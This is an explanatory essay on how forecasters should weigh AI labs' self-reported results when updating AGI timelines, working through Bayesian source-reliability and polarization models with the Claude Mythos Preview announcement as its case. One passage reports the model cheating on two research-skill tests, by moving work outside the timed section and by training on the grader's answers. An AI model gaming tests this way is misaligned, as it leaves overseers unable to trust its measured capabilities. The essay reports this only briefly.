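# Trust in AI developers' self-reported results and rational disagreement over AGI timelines

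## What are forecasters doing when they believe or doubt a lab's announcement?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across most cognitive work, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when one will arrive. Forecasters rely heavily on self-reported results, meaning the benchmark scores, capabilities and research findings that an AI company announces about its own system. They have little choice, since the company has the system before anyone else does. But the company also chooses which results to publish, so a forecaster reading an announcement has to judge both how capable the system is and how far to trust the company's account of it.

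On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it decided not to release generally because, it said, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap in scores" over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI has to reproduce known security flaws in real open-source software, the new model scored 0.83 and the old one 0.67. Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

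The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He argued that the testers had made the model's task much easier than it would be in real life by turning off sandboxing (a protection that confines a program), that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified form, and that the new model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

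The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the same announcement in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It fed the staff survey, among other evidence, into a model of when AI will take over programming. The group thought Anthropic's employees were probably overestimating the speed-up in coding, and Kokotajlo's own best guess was twofold. Its forecasts still came out slightly earlier than before. Unlike the reader who felt duped, the group discounted the survey figure and kept using it, but neither accused Anthropic of inventing anything.

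### What a lab publishes, and who can check it

A large release usually comes with a table of benchmark scores (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a system card covering tests of ability and safety, and often a separate research post. These contain different kinds of evidence. The Mythos card includes scores that anyone with access to the model could try to reproduce. It also includes a survey of 18 employees, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and a company officer's judgement that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic called the basis for that judgement "inherently difficult" to make legible to others.

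Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners for defensive security work. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that distribution stayed strictly limited until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version for general use. Some of the tests were also private. Anthropic measured its rate of progress by adapting a public index that merges many benchmarks into one scale and adding its own benchmarks, which made up most of the total. On that index, the company's progress became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where one puts the bend in the trend line. The method is public, but outsiders cannot rerun it on the same data.

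Trade secrets also keep some of the evidence from readers. Anthropic concluded that human researchers, rather than earlier AI models, had produced the gains it could identify. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people involved, which it conceded was also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. It did give outside reviewers more detail, and two evaluation groups, METR and Epoch AI, tested the model before the announcement. Such access helps evaluators more than readers. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it could publish its main conclusions. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

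### Turning a report into a change of forecast

A careful timeline is a probability distribution over years, which people often shorten to its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Forecasters also date different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written days before the Mythos announcement, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its whole staff of human programmers. The group sets a higher bar for AGI, which must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave AGI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026),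 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen other events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, so two forecasters with different dates may not disagree.

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change such a probability. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the forecaster gave the hypothesis before reading the report. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 20 per cent chance has prior odds of 1 to 4. A report with a likelihood ratio of 2 would change those odds to 2 to 4, raising the probability to 33 per cent. A ratio of 1 would leave the forecast at 20 per cent, and a ratio of one half would lower it to 11 per cent.

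Forecasters seldom publish their likelihood ratios, but one can calculate them from the forecasters' probabilities before and after an update. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the forecaster raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30. All the evidence behind that change therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of roughly 2.4.

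The likelihood ratio compares how probable a lab's description of its new model as a leap would be if the model were one with how probable it would be if the model weren't. A forecaster's estimate of this ratio depends on how much they trust the lab. If the lab would call the model a leap either way, the ratio is near 1 and the description shouldn't change anyone's view of the model.

### Acceptance, discounting and reversal

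A forecaster can respond to a lab's claim in three ways. The first is acceptance, which means treating the claim as if they had established it themselves. Mowshowitz comes close to this when he asks why anyone needed METR's investigators before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal pace. The second is discounting, which means becoming more confident in the claim, but less so than if they fully trusted the lab. The third is reversal, which means becoming less confident in the claim because the lab made it. This makes sense only if the lab is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

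The AI Futures Project shows how much work careful discounting takes. Kokotajlo reduced the survey's fourfold figure to two after comparing it with a METR study that had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, and a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. He also used the survey to estimate growth. An earlier survey had put the speed-up at 1.25, so the gain over working unaided had risen twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3. If employees exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time, the exaggeration cancels out of the growth rate, so the surveys can still show the trend even if they overstate the level. This reasoning is sound, but the two surveys are not closely comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean across technical staff. Kokotajlo assumed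 much slower growth than the raw numbers imply.

Marcus is harder to place. He seems to have given the demonstration much less weight but did not dismiss it. "We were played" sounds like a reversal, but in the same post he called the demonstration a proof of concept that regulators and engineers needed to act on.

The difference between a steep discount and a reversal decides whether one announcement can send two people in opposite directions. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, work this out with a simple model. A source is reliable with probability ρ, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it answers at random, and says "yes" with probability a whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, a "yes" has probability ρ + a(1 − ρ). If it is false, only the random source can produce one, with probability a(1 −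 ρ). Dividing the first by the second gives

likelihood ratio = 1 + ρ / (a(1 − ρ))

Henderson and Gebharter invert this ratio, so theirs is below 1 when this one is above 1. The ratio stays above 1 however small ρ is, as long as there is any trust at all. Every such reader who hears "yes" therefore raises their probability, and the ratio is larger for readers with more trust.

If a is one half, a trusting reader who thinks the source 80 per cent likely to be reliable gets a ratio of 9, and a wary reader who thinks it 20 per cent likely gets 1.5. If the trusting reader starts at 50 per cent and the wary one at 20, they end at 90 and 27. Both have moved towards the claim, though the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 63 and an onlooker might well say that the announcement had divided them. More evidence of the same sort would bring them together, although the wary reader's discounting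 can delay that for a long time. After ten such reports from ten independent sources, each of which the wary reader trusts no more than the first, that reader stands at about 94 per cent.

Belief polarization occurs when two people see the same evidence and the one with the higher estimate raises it while the one with the lower estimate lowers it. This requires one person's likelihood ratio to be above 1 and the other's to be below 1. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2026) reviews why this is hard to produce among people who follow Bayes' rule. If they disagree about a single question and agree on how probable the evidence is under each answer, an existing theorem shows that no shared signal can polarize them. They must also be uncertain about a second matter, such as the lab's honesty or competence. In Henderson and Gebharter's model, however, even that is not enough when there is only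 one report, because the worst source the model allows answers at random.

### Score, capability, timeline

In an announcement, a lab usually invites readers to believe three claims, each stronger than the last. Much of the argument about Mythos came from people doubting different claims.

The score claim is that Mythos Preview got 0.83 on CyberGym, with one attempt at each task. Such a claim can be wrong for mundane reasons. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic corrected scores on another security benchmark after finding that the grader had rejected correct answers. The model also cheated in two tests of research skill, once by moving work outside the timed part of the program and once by training on the answers the grader would use. Anthropic reports that it caught and excluded these runs.

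The capability claim is that the model can do the work the test is meant to represent, in this case that of a skilled security researcher. CyberGym gives the AI a description of a flaw that somebody has already found, which a real attacker would not have. Marcus's complaint about sandboxing is also a doubt about whether the test represents real work, since a model that breaks into a program with its protection turned off may fail when it is on. Anthropic also reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws with little human steering, but in April most readers had only Anthropic's word for how hard those cases were.

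The timeline claim is that AGI is therefore nearer. To accept it, a forecaster needs a reason to think the progress is broad, because even superb skill at breaking into software could be weak evidence about cognitive work in general. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of the announcement, looked for such a reason in Anthropic's index. It converted the reported jump into a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The jump amounted to about 2.86 doublings in two months, from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours. The author then projected the horizon forward with a doubling every month, but warned that all the numbers were extremely uncertain and that he did not think this course likely.

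Doubt about whether an announced capability is real can greatly reduce how much the announcement should change an AGI forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a certain capability has a 60 per cent chance of existing by now if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. Seeing the capability at first hand would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise a 20 per cent forecast of AGI by 2030 to 33 per cent. Now suppose the forecaster has only the lab's announcement, which the lab would make with probability 0.9 if the capability is real and 0.5 if it is not, perhaps because a good score misled its own staff. The announcement then has probability 0.74 if AGI is coming by 2030 (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) and 0.62 if it is not. The ratio drops to about 1.2, and the forecast rises only from 20 per cent to 23 per cent. A forecaster who barely updates on a record score may therefore still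 believe that the lab reported the score accurately.

### What "rational" means here

Henderson and Gebharter count readers as unbiased if they update by Bayes' rule and do not let their like or dislike of the conclusion set their initial level of trust. In the debate about polarization, "rational" means roughly that a person's beliefs are coherent and change according to Bayes' rule when evidence comes in.

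The standard does constrain forecasters. Someone who dismisses Anthropic's staff survey as hype cannot give full weight to the same card's list of the model's blunders, unless they have a reason to think the company reports failures more reliably than successes. There may well be such a reason. Coherence also requires that a forecaster's probability today equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after the next report, weighted by how likely each outcome seems. Anyone who was sure that METR would confirm Anthropic's account should therefore already have moved most of the way to the view that METR's report would justify. This is Mowshowitz's complaint about forecasters who changed their minds in November. Lifland and colleagues, at least, had not been sure. They took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of such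 a large speed-up by then was below 4 per cent under even the most aggressive of their August models, so a large revision was the coherent response for people who held that forecast.

Coherence cannot establish whether 4 per cent was a sensible figure to hold in August. In the simple model above, a reader who thinks a lab is only 1 per cent likely to be reliable will move from 20 per cent to 20.3 on hearing its biggest announcement of the year. Another reader, who treats every press release as near certain, will move up sharply each time. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but at least one of them started from a very bad estimate of how often labs get things right.

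## When does distrust turn a claim into evidence against itself?

In Henderson and Gebharter's model, even a reader who thinks a lab is only 1 per cent likely to be reliable becomes slightly more confident in its claims. This is because the model, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out in 2003, treats an unreliable source as one that answers at random. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere later built a model in which a source can also be anti-reliable, meaning that its reports are more likely to be false than true. A reader who thinks a lab's announcements are unrelated to the truth has grounds for ignoring them, but only a reader who thinks they are wrong more often than right has grounds for believing the opposite.

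### Sources that answer at random

Under Henderson and Gebharter's formula, a single "yes" can't count as evidence against the hypothesis, however implausible the reader found it beforehand. This is because, if *a* is the chance that an unreliable source says "yes", the probability of hearing "yes" is at least *a* when the hypothesis is true and at most *a* when it is false.

The model also assumes that a source's reliability doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. That is doubtful for an AI lab, which may be more tempted to exaggerate when it has no breakthrough. The proof holds without this assumption, because a lab with no breakthrough still says "yes" with probability at most *a*, however unreliable such labs are. But the proof does require that unreliable labs say "yes" equally often with and without a breakthrough.

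A report can raise a reader's confidence in a claim while lowering their trust in its source. In the model, a "yes" raises trust only if the reader had thought the hypothesis more probable than a. The wary reader in the earlier example, who went from 20 per cent to 27 on the claim, would also lower their estimate of the chance that the source is reliable from 20 per cent to 9. Marcus's mixed reaction to the Mythos announcement may have followed this pattern. One announcement can therefore polarize two readers over a lab's honesty, although in this model it cannot polarize them over the claim.

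The value of a also determines how much good and bad news should change a reader's mind. Suppose an unreliable lab would announce success nine times in ten, and the reader again gives the lab a 20 per cent chance of being reliable. An announcement of success then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.28, which would move someone from 50 per cent to 56. An admission of failure has a ratio of 0.29, which would move the same person from 50 per cent to 22. A reader can therefore coherently give little weight to Anthropic's staff survey but take the same document's list of the model's blunders seriously.

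### Sources that are wrong more often than chance

In Olsson and Angere's model, the reader holds a distribution over how reliable the source might be, from 0 (always false) to 1 (always true). For a single report, only the average of that distribution, M, matters. The likelihood ratio is M / (1 − M), so the report is evidence against its own claim whenever M is below one half. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a used-car dealer who praises one car over another, which leads the buyer to think the other car is better.

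In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) describes a case in which a very small difference in trust makes two people move in opposite directions on hearing the same claim. Mary thinks a proposition 75 per cent likely, John thinks it 25 per cent likely, and both hear the same source assert it. Mary's average trust in the source is 0.54 and John's is 0.46, so both consider it about as reliable as a coin toss. After one message, Mary's confidence in the proposition rises to about 78 per cent and John's falls to about 22. In Olsson's simulation, repeated messages make them almost certain of opposite conclusions. Olsson calls a source "biased" when it systematically gives false information. People usually call a lab biased when they mean that it favours its own products, which is a much weaker charge and does not justify John's reaction.

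Olsson also runs the example with John and Mary both starting with trust in the source of exactly 0.5. The first message doesn't change their beliefs about the proposition, but Mary, who expected it, now trusts the source more, and John trusts it less. The second message then moves their beliefs in opposite directions. If this were sound, a reader could come to treat a lab's claims as evidence for the opposite merely because the reader doubted them at first.

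It is not sound, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) identify the general problem in *Formal models of source reliability*. Researchers usually run the model one report at a time, and after each report the model drops the link that the report created between the hypothesis and the source's reliability. Updating on both messages together removes the effect. A source with reliability x would say "yes" twice with probability x² if the proposition is true and (1 − x)² if it is false. When x averages one half, these probabilities have the same average, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and John and Mary should both keep their original beliefs. A claim can count as evidence against itself only if the listener distrusts the source from the start, and disbelieving the claim is not enough.

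### How much suspicion reversal takes

The two models fit into one if a source can be of three kinds. Let it be truthful with probability t, anti-reliable with probability u, and otherwise random, saying "yes" with probability a. A truthful source says "yes" exactly when the hypothesis is true, and an anti-reliable one exactly when it is false. Then

likelihood ratio = (t + a(1 − t − u)) / (u + a(1 − t − u))

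The random part is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it affects the size of the change but never its direction. The claim lowers belief exactly when u is greater than t. Setting u to zero gives Henderson and Gebharter's result. When a is 1/2, Olsson's average M equals 1/2 + (t − u)/2, so his condition for reversal is the same.

Suppose that random reports are positive half the time. For a believer in the lab, with t = 0.6 and u = 0.05, a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 3.4 and raises credence in the claim from 50 per cent to about 78 per cent. For a sceptic, with t = 0.1 and u = 0.3, the ratio is two-thirds and credence falls from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent. A single announcement has polarized their beliefs, even though both followed Bayes' rule. The sceptic thinks it most likely, at 60 per cent, that the lab's statements are random, but loses confidence in the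 claim because he considers the lab three times as likely to be anti-reliable as truthful.

These figures concern only whether the announced capability is real. We assumed earlier that the capability had a 60 per cent chance of existing by now if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 30 per cent chance if not. On those assumptions, a 20 per cent forecast of AGI by 2030 would rise to 26 per cent for the believer and fall to 18 per cent for the sceptic. The sceptic's forecast would therefore fall by only two points, even though the announcement makes the sceptic think the capability is less likely to exist.

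### Why a motive to hype is not enough

If a lab would announce success whether or not it had succeeded, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should ignore the announcement. Many readers go further and disbelieve companies because they gain from announcing success, but under the model that incentive doesn't by itself make an announcement evidence against success.

A reader can hardly be certain of this, and any remaining chance of honesty raises the ratio. Someone who gives a lab a 10 per cent chance of being truthful and a 90 per cent chance of announcing success regardless gets a ratio of 1.11, and should move from 30 per cent to 32. The reversal also weakens if the sceptic above suspects hype. If the random part of the lab's behaviour always produces a "yes", the sceptic's ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.78 and their estimate falls only to 25 per cent.

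To treat a lab's announcement as evidence against itself, a reader needs a reason to think the lab is more likely to make it when it is false. For example, a lab with a real breakthrough might keep quiet to protect its lead, while a lab without one might claim a breakthrough to reassure its investors. If the first lab would announce with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.7, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 0.71 and counts against the breakthrough. This doesn't require either lab to be a habitual liar, but it does require evidence that the particular companies behave this way.

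*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes him making the same point about flying saucers. He argues that the many embarrassing people who believe in saucers are no evidence against aliens, unless aliens would make such cults rarer by suppressing them. A source also needs knowledge to be reliably wrong. According to *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, there are "a million ways to get it wrong", and one cannot reach the truth simply by negating the conclusions of faulty reasoning. A source that knows nothing will be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. An AI lab knows a great deal about its own model, so it could in principle be reliably wrong about it, whereas a badly informed commentator could be so only by luck.

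### What coherence permits

In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, the economists Noor and Yang (2026) work out how far distrust can go before it stops being rational in the Bayesian sense. They consider a person who receives a signal and an official account of how probable that signal is in each state of the world. They show that a set of axioms, or conditions on how the person's choices respond to signals, together amount to Bayes' rule with complete trust in the account.

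One of those axioms, Homogeneity, expresses the assumption of trust. It requires a person to draw the same conclusion from a signal if it becomes rarer by the same factor in every state. Noor and Yang use the example of a text message asking for money to show how distrust breaks this rule. A message from a relative suggests that the relative is in trouble. An acquaintance would hardly ever send one, so the reader suspects a scam, even if a genuine request from an acquaintance would be just as good a sign of need.

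Noor and Yang then drop Homogeneity and keep the other axioms. The person must update by Bayes' rule as if the signal came from the official process with probability τ (the person's trust) and from an alternative process otherwise. If the alternative is uninformative, as when a sender reports success whatever happens, belief always ends up between the prior and where full trust would have put it. So people who suspect a lab of hyping its work discount its claims, as in the simpler model.

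The discount also depends on how surprising the claim is. Suppose a lab says that its test gives a pass 90 per cent of the time if a capability is real and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. For a reader who fully trusts the lab, a reported pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. For a reader who sees an even chance that the lab would announce a pass whatever the result, the ratio is 1.7, which raises a 20 per cent probability that the capability is real to 30 per cent. If the test were harder, with pass rates of 9 per cent and 1 per cent, the ratio under full trust would still be 9, but the distrustful reader's would fall to 1.08, raising the probability only to 21 per cent. An honest lab would rarely report a pass on the harder test, so such a report mostly suggests that the lab would have announced a pass anyway. A coherent reader with a fixed, moderate level of distrust can therefore accept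 much of a lab's ordinary news but almost none of its most dramatic claims.

If the alternative process makes a claim more likely when it is false, the reader can treat the claim as evidence against itself, which economists call a backfire effect. Noor and Yang's axioms allow this reversal, though they set it aside in some of their later results. Reversal is easier when the claim is rare. In the demanding test, for example, a reader might be 85 per cent sure of the lab's account but think that otherwise the lab announces a pass 10 per cent of the time when the capability is real and 90 per cent of the time when it is not. An announced pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.64, so the reader reverses despite mostly trusting the lab. The rule that u must exceed t for reversal holds when truthful and anti-reliable labs would make the claim equally often. If truthful labs would seldom make it,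 the claim can come mostly from anti-reliable ones.

Noor and Yang assume that the reader's trust and picture of the alternative stay the same whatever process the sender describes. They acknowledge that the description may affect trust, and it probably does when a lab chooses its own benchmark.

Both the believer and the sceptic can therefore be coherent, but it is harder to explain how a sceptic could come to have such a low opinion of a lab. Merdes and colleagues simulated readers who received ten reports from one source and could judge it only by whether its reports fitted what they already believed. The readers began with an average trust of two-thirds. They failed to detect when the source was mostly wrong, even when they used Olsson's model, which allows for anti-reliability. Someone with no independent access to the facts cannot tell a consistent liar from a consistent truth-teller.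 Readers who never revised their trust did about as well as those who did. Telling the readers how often the hypothesis was true in general helped in some cases, but large errors remained.

Merdes and colleagues also give a practical argument for leaving anti-reliability out of a model. If systematic liars are rare, a reader who never considers that a source might be one avoids mistaking honest sources for liars, and may end up with more accurate beliefs. But a systematic liar will badly mislead such a reader.

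### Whether people actually reverse

Collins and colleagues tested how people respond to unreliable sources in a series of online experiments. In Experiment 1a, 99 people, mostly recruited through email lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated claims on six everyday topics from 0 (not at all convincing) to 10 (completely convincing). They then rated each claim again after reading who had made it. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Other participants read a more plausible claim, that the best remedy is to drink plenty.

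Reliable sources raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points. Unreliable sources lowered them by 0.72 points (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 1.15), or about half a standard deviation. The fall was larger in Experiment 2a, which repeated the study with 79 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. There it was 1.73 points, or 1.08 standard deviations. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, the ratings should have stayed the same or risen. Collins and colleagues concluded that people do sometimes treat sources as anti-reliable.

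Experiment 3 was less clear. In two batches of 120 and 296 people, participants read that someone had made either an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a second, neutral claim by the same person, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. A third group rated only the neutral claim. Ratings were 0.64 points lower after an unexpected first claim than after an expected one, so the unexpected claim had reduced people's trust in the source. Ratings were also 0.56 points lower than in the group with no first claim, but Collins and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from a negligible effect and drew no firm conclusion about anti-reliability. Even a clearer difference would not have established anti-reliability, because most people place some trust in a stranger, and losing that trust would lower their rating of the second claim without making them treat it as evidence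 against itself.

The same problem affects the first two experiments. Participants first rated a claim with no source attached, and some may have assumed that a sensible person was behind it. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove this apparent support, and the rating would fall back to the participant's view of the claim on its own merits, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts for a worthless source. The experiments had no condition in which participants first rated the claim as one that nobody in particular had endorsed, so they cannot distinguish this loss of apparent support from a real reversal. The fall in Experiment 2a is large for such an explanation, but the design does not rule it out.

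The choice of sources also makes a general reversal hard to justify. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), an early conference version of the study, lists the five unreliable sources besides the drug addict: an oven salesperson on commission, a junior sports reporter with a poor record of picking winners, a five-year-old with a toy weather station, a used-car salesperson, and a housewife with three children who enjoys knitting and has an opinion about nightclubs. Most of these people simply know little about the subject. A child guessing the temperature in Stockholm is no more likely to be wrong than a coin flip, so a reader has no reason to believe the opposite of what the child says.

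Experiment 2a also left out the car item, because its "expected" and "unexpected" versions had not worked as intended. So the larger of the two falls came from the experiment without a used-car dealer, the example Collins and colleagues use to explain anti-reliability. The published results are averages over topics, so they do not show how much each source contributed.

### From valium to benchmark scores

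A claim is uninformative if the speaker would make it whether or not it was true. A drug addict's recommendation of valium for a cough is presumably such a claim, so if participants took it as evidence that valium does not work, they went further than the motive warrants. An AI lab may also have a motive to report a good benchmark score, but a reader who concludes from that motive alone that the lab did badly makes the same mistake.

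The two differ greatly in other ways. The company has run the test and knows the result. It publishes a specific number with a description of the method, and it may suffer if someone later gets a different answer. An oven seller on commission who praises the oven's steady temperature is a closer match, because the seller knows the product and has a motive to sell it, though the average doesn't show how participants reacted to that item. Even so, the seller is making a one-off sales pitch to someone who will probably never test the oven.

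Collins and colleagues distinguish cases where a source's word is itself the evidence, as when a doctor says that a patient has a disease, from cases where the source passes on evidence from elsewhere, as when the doctor reports a laboratory result. Their experiments concern the first kind, while a score claim is mostly an example of the second. Errors in passing on a result usually weaken it as evidence. They would reverse it only if failures were more likely to be reported as passes than real passes were. A sceptic who treats a published score as evidence against the lab's claim is accusing the lab of reporting that is about that unreliable. The accusation is easier to defend when an executive says that a new model is a leap towards AGI, because the company's word is then the only evidence and no test result limits what it can say.

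## How can conflicting reports push equally rational people apart?

A single announcement pushes two people in opposite directions only if one of them thinks the lab is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true, and few readers distrust a lab that much. But critics usually respond to big announcements. Marcus published his objections to Mythos a day after Anthropic announced it, and many people who followed the story will have read both. When two sources contradict each other, readers who give both some credit can still move in opposite directions if they disagree about which deserves more.

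### A lab, a critic and two readers

Henderson and Gebharter illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who receive one report in favour of a hypothesis and one against it. Suppose a lab announces a breakthrough and a critic denies it. Before hearing either report, Alice thinks the breakthrough is 75 per cent likely to be real, and Bob thinks it is 25 per cent likely. Alice gives the lab a 60 per cent chance of being reliable and the critic 40 per cent, while Bob gives the lab 40 per cent and the critic 60 per cent. An unreliable source again answers at random, here saying "yes" 40 per cent of the time (a = 0.4).

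A "yes" has the likelihood ratio given earlier, 1 + ρ / (a(1 − ρ)). For a "no", the calculation starts from the fact that only an unreliable source would deny a real breakthrough, which gives

likelihood ratio of a "no" = (1 − a)(1 − ρ) / (ρ + (1 − a)(1 − ρ))

If the two sources are independent, the reader multiplies the two ratios together.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 75% | 25% |
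| Likelihood ratio of the lab's "yes" | 4.75 | 2.67 |
| Belief after the announcement | 93% | 47% |
| Likelihood ratio of the critic's "no" | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Belief after both reports | 87% | 20% |

Alice's combined ratio is 2.25 and Bob's is 0.76, so she ends up more confident than she began and he ends up less confident. Neither treats the lab or the critic as a liar. Both become more confident after the lab's report and less confident after the critic's, but the critic's report lowers Bob's confidence by more than the lab's raised it. Because they move in the same direction after each report, the polarization appears only when one compares their final confidence with their initial confidence.

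Their starting opinions about the breakthrough don't affect which way they move. If Alice had started at 25 per cent and Bob at 75, with the same trust as before, they would have finished closer together, at 43 and 70. If both had started at 50, they would have finished at 69 and 43. A difference in trust is enough to divide people who initially agreed about the technology.

Whether conflicting reports push people apart depends on how much each person trusts one source relative to the other. If Alice trusted everybody and Bob trusted hardly anybody, but each trusted the lab and the critic equally, they would move in the same direction. A specific preference for critics over companies would therefore produce this kind of split, but general cynicism about public statements would not.

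Henderson and Gebharter give both sources the same a for simplicity, but this assumption fits poorly when one is a company with a product to sell and the other is a commentator known for his doubts. If an unreliable lab would instead announce success nine times in ten, and an unreliable critic would deny it nine times in ten, each report is weaker evidence because the reader could have predicted it. Even so, Alice's confidence still rises to 82 per cent and Bob's still falls to 18.

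Henderson and Gebharter also find that at most a quarter of the possible combinations of trust levels lead to polarization, however much evidence is added. When a is one half, half of the possible pairs of trust levels would make Alice more confident and half would make Bob less confident, so both happen in a quarter of the combinations. In another quarter they move towards each other, and in the remaining half they move in the same direction. Any other value of a reduces the share that polarizes (to about 15 per cent when a is 0.9), and so does an unequal number of positive and negative reports.

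This one-in-four figure is a share of the mathematically possible combinations and doesn't measure how often real people hold each one. The model starts with no link between expecting AGI soon and trusting the labs. If people who expect AGI soon also tend to trust the labs, conflicting reports will polarize people more often than one time in four.

Little evidence suggests that this mechanism explains polarization in experiments. In the best-known study (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies with opposite findings, and each side reportedly became more convinced of its own view. Henderson and Gebharter doubt that their model explains this result, because the participants read both studies in the same format and had no prior reason to trust one more than the other. They think the mechanism is more likely to operate outside the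 laboratory, where people already have opinions about newspapers, the police or forensic tests. Someone reading about an AI company is in the same situation.

### Disagreeing about the source

Alice and Bob also revise how much they trust the source. In this model, a "yes" multiplies the odds that its source is reliable by h/a, where h is the probability the reader gave the hypothesis beforehand and a is the probability that a random source would say "yes". The lab's announcement therefore raises Alice's trust in the lab from 60 per cent to 74 and lowers Bob's from 40 to 29, although it makes both of them more confident of the breakthrough. Their trust moves in opposite directions because Alice thought an honest source was more likely than a random one to say "yes", and Bob thought it was less likely.

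The critic's denial drives them further apart. After both reports, Alice trusts the lab at 69 per cent and the critic at only 7, since the critic has contradicted both her opinion and a source she respects. Bob trusts the lab at 13 per cent and the critic at 57. Their gap on the lab's reliability has grown from 20 points to 56.

This affects how they respond to the next dispute. Suppose the lab then announces an unrelated result, the critic denies that too, and both readers think it 50 per cent likely beforehand. With their original levels of trust, Alice would have ended at 69 per cent and Bob at 43. With their new levels, Alice ends at 85 and Bob at 33, so the gap between them grows from 26 points to about 51. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If reliability is a lasting trait and nobody has yet found out who was right the first time, the first dispute is legitimate evidence about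 whom to believe in the second. A few such disputes could also create a link between expecting AGI soon and trusting the labs, even though there was none at the start.

Danenberg shows that public evidence can polarize people on two questions at once if it links the questions without answering either. In one example, one person gives each question a 62.5 per cent chance of having the answer "high", and another gives each a 37.5 per cent chance. They then learn only that both questions have the same answer. The first person's probability for each question rises to 75 per cent, and the second person's falls to 25 per cent. A public dispute between a lab and a critic over a claimed breakthrough has a similar effect, because it links the question of whether the breakthrough is real to the question of whom to believe.

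### Counting the same claim twice

Bob was right to trust the lab less after its claim and to apply that lower trust to its next claim, but he would be wrong to apply it to the claim that lowered it. The announcement should raise his credence from 25 to 47 per cent, which already accounts for the chance that the lab is unreliable. If he first cut his trust to 29 per cent and then used that figure to weigh the same announcement, he would reach only 40 per cent, because he would be counting the claim's implausibility against it twice, once through his low prior and again through his reduced trust.

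Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. People who pre-screen first use an expert's statements to judge the expert's credibility, then use that judgment to interpret the same statements. Hsiaw and Cheng argue that this explains why people who disagree about the facts so often disagree about the experts too. In their model, people who share the same priors, receive the same information and make the same mistake still end up in lasting disagreement if they meet the experts in a different order.

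A small example shows how the order of reports can matter. A reader thinks a breakthrough is 50 per cent likely, gives both the lab and the critic a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, and assumes an unreliable source is equally likely to say "yes" or "no". The lab's claim and the critic's denial are equally strong, so they should cancel out and leave the reader at 50 per cent in either order. But a reader who pre-screens and hears the lab first rises to 75 per cent. The critic's denial then seems surprising, so the reader cuts the critic's reliability to one third before weighing the denial, and ends at 60 per cent. A reader who makes the same mistake but hears the critic first ends at 40 per cent. The two readers started with identical opinions and end on opposite sides only because they heard the reports in a different order.

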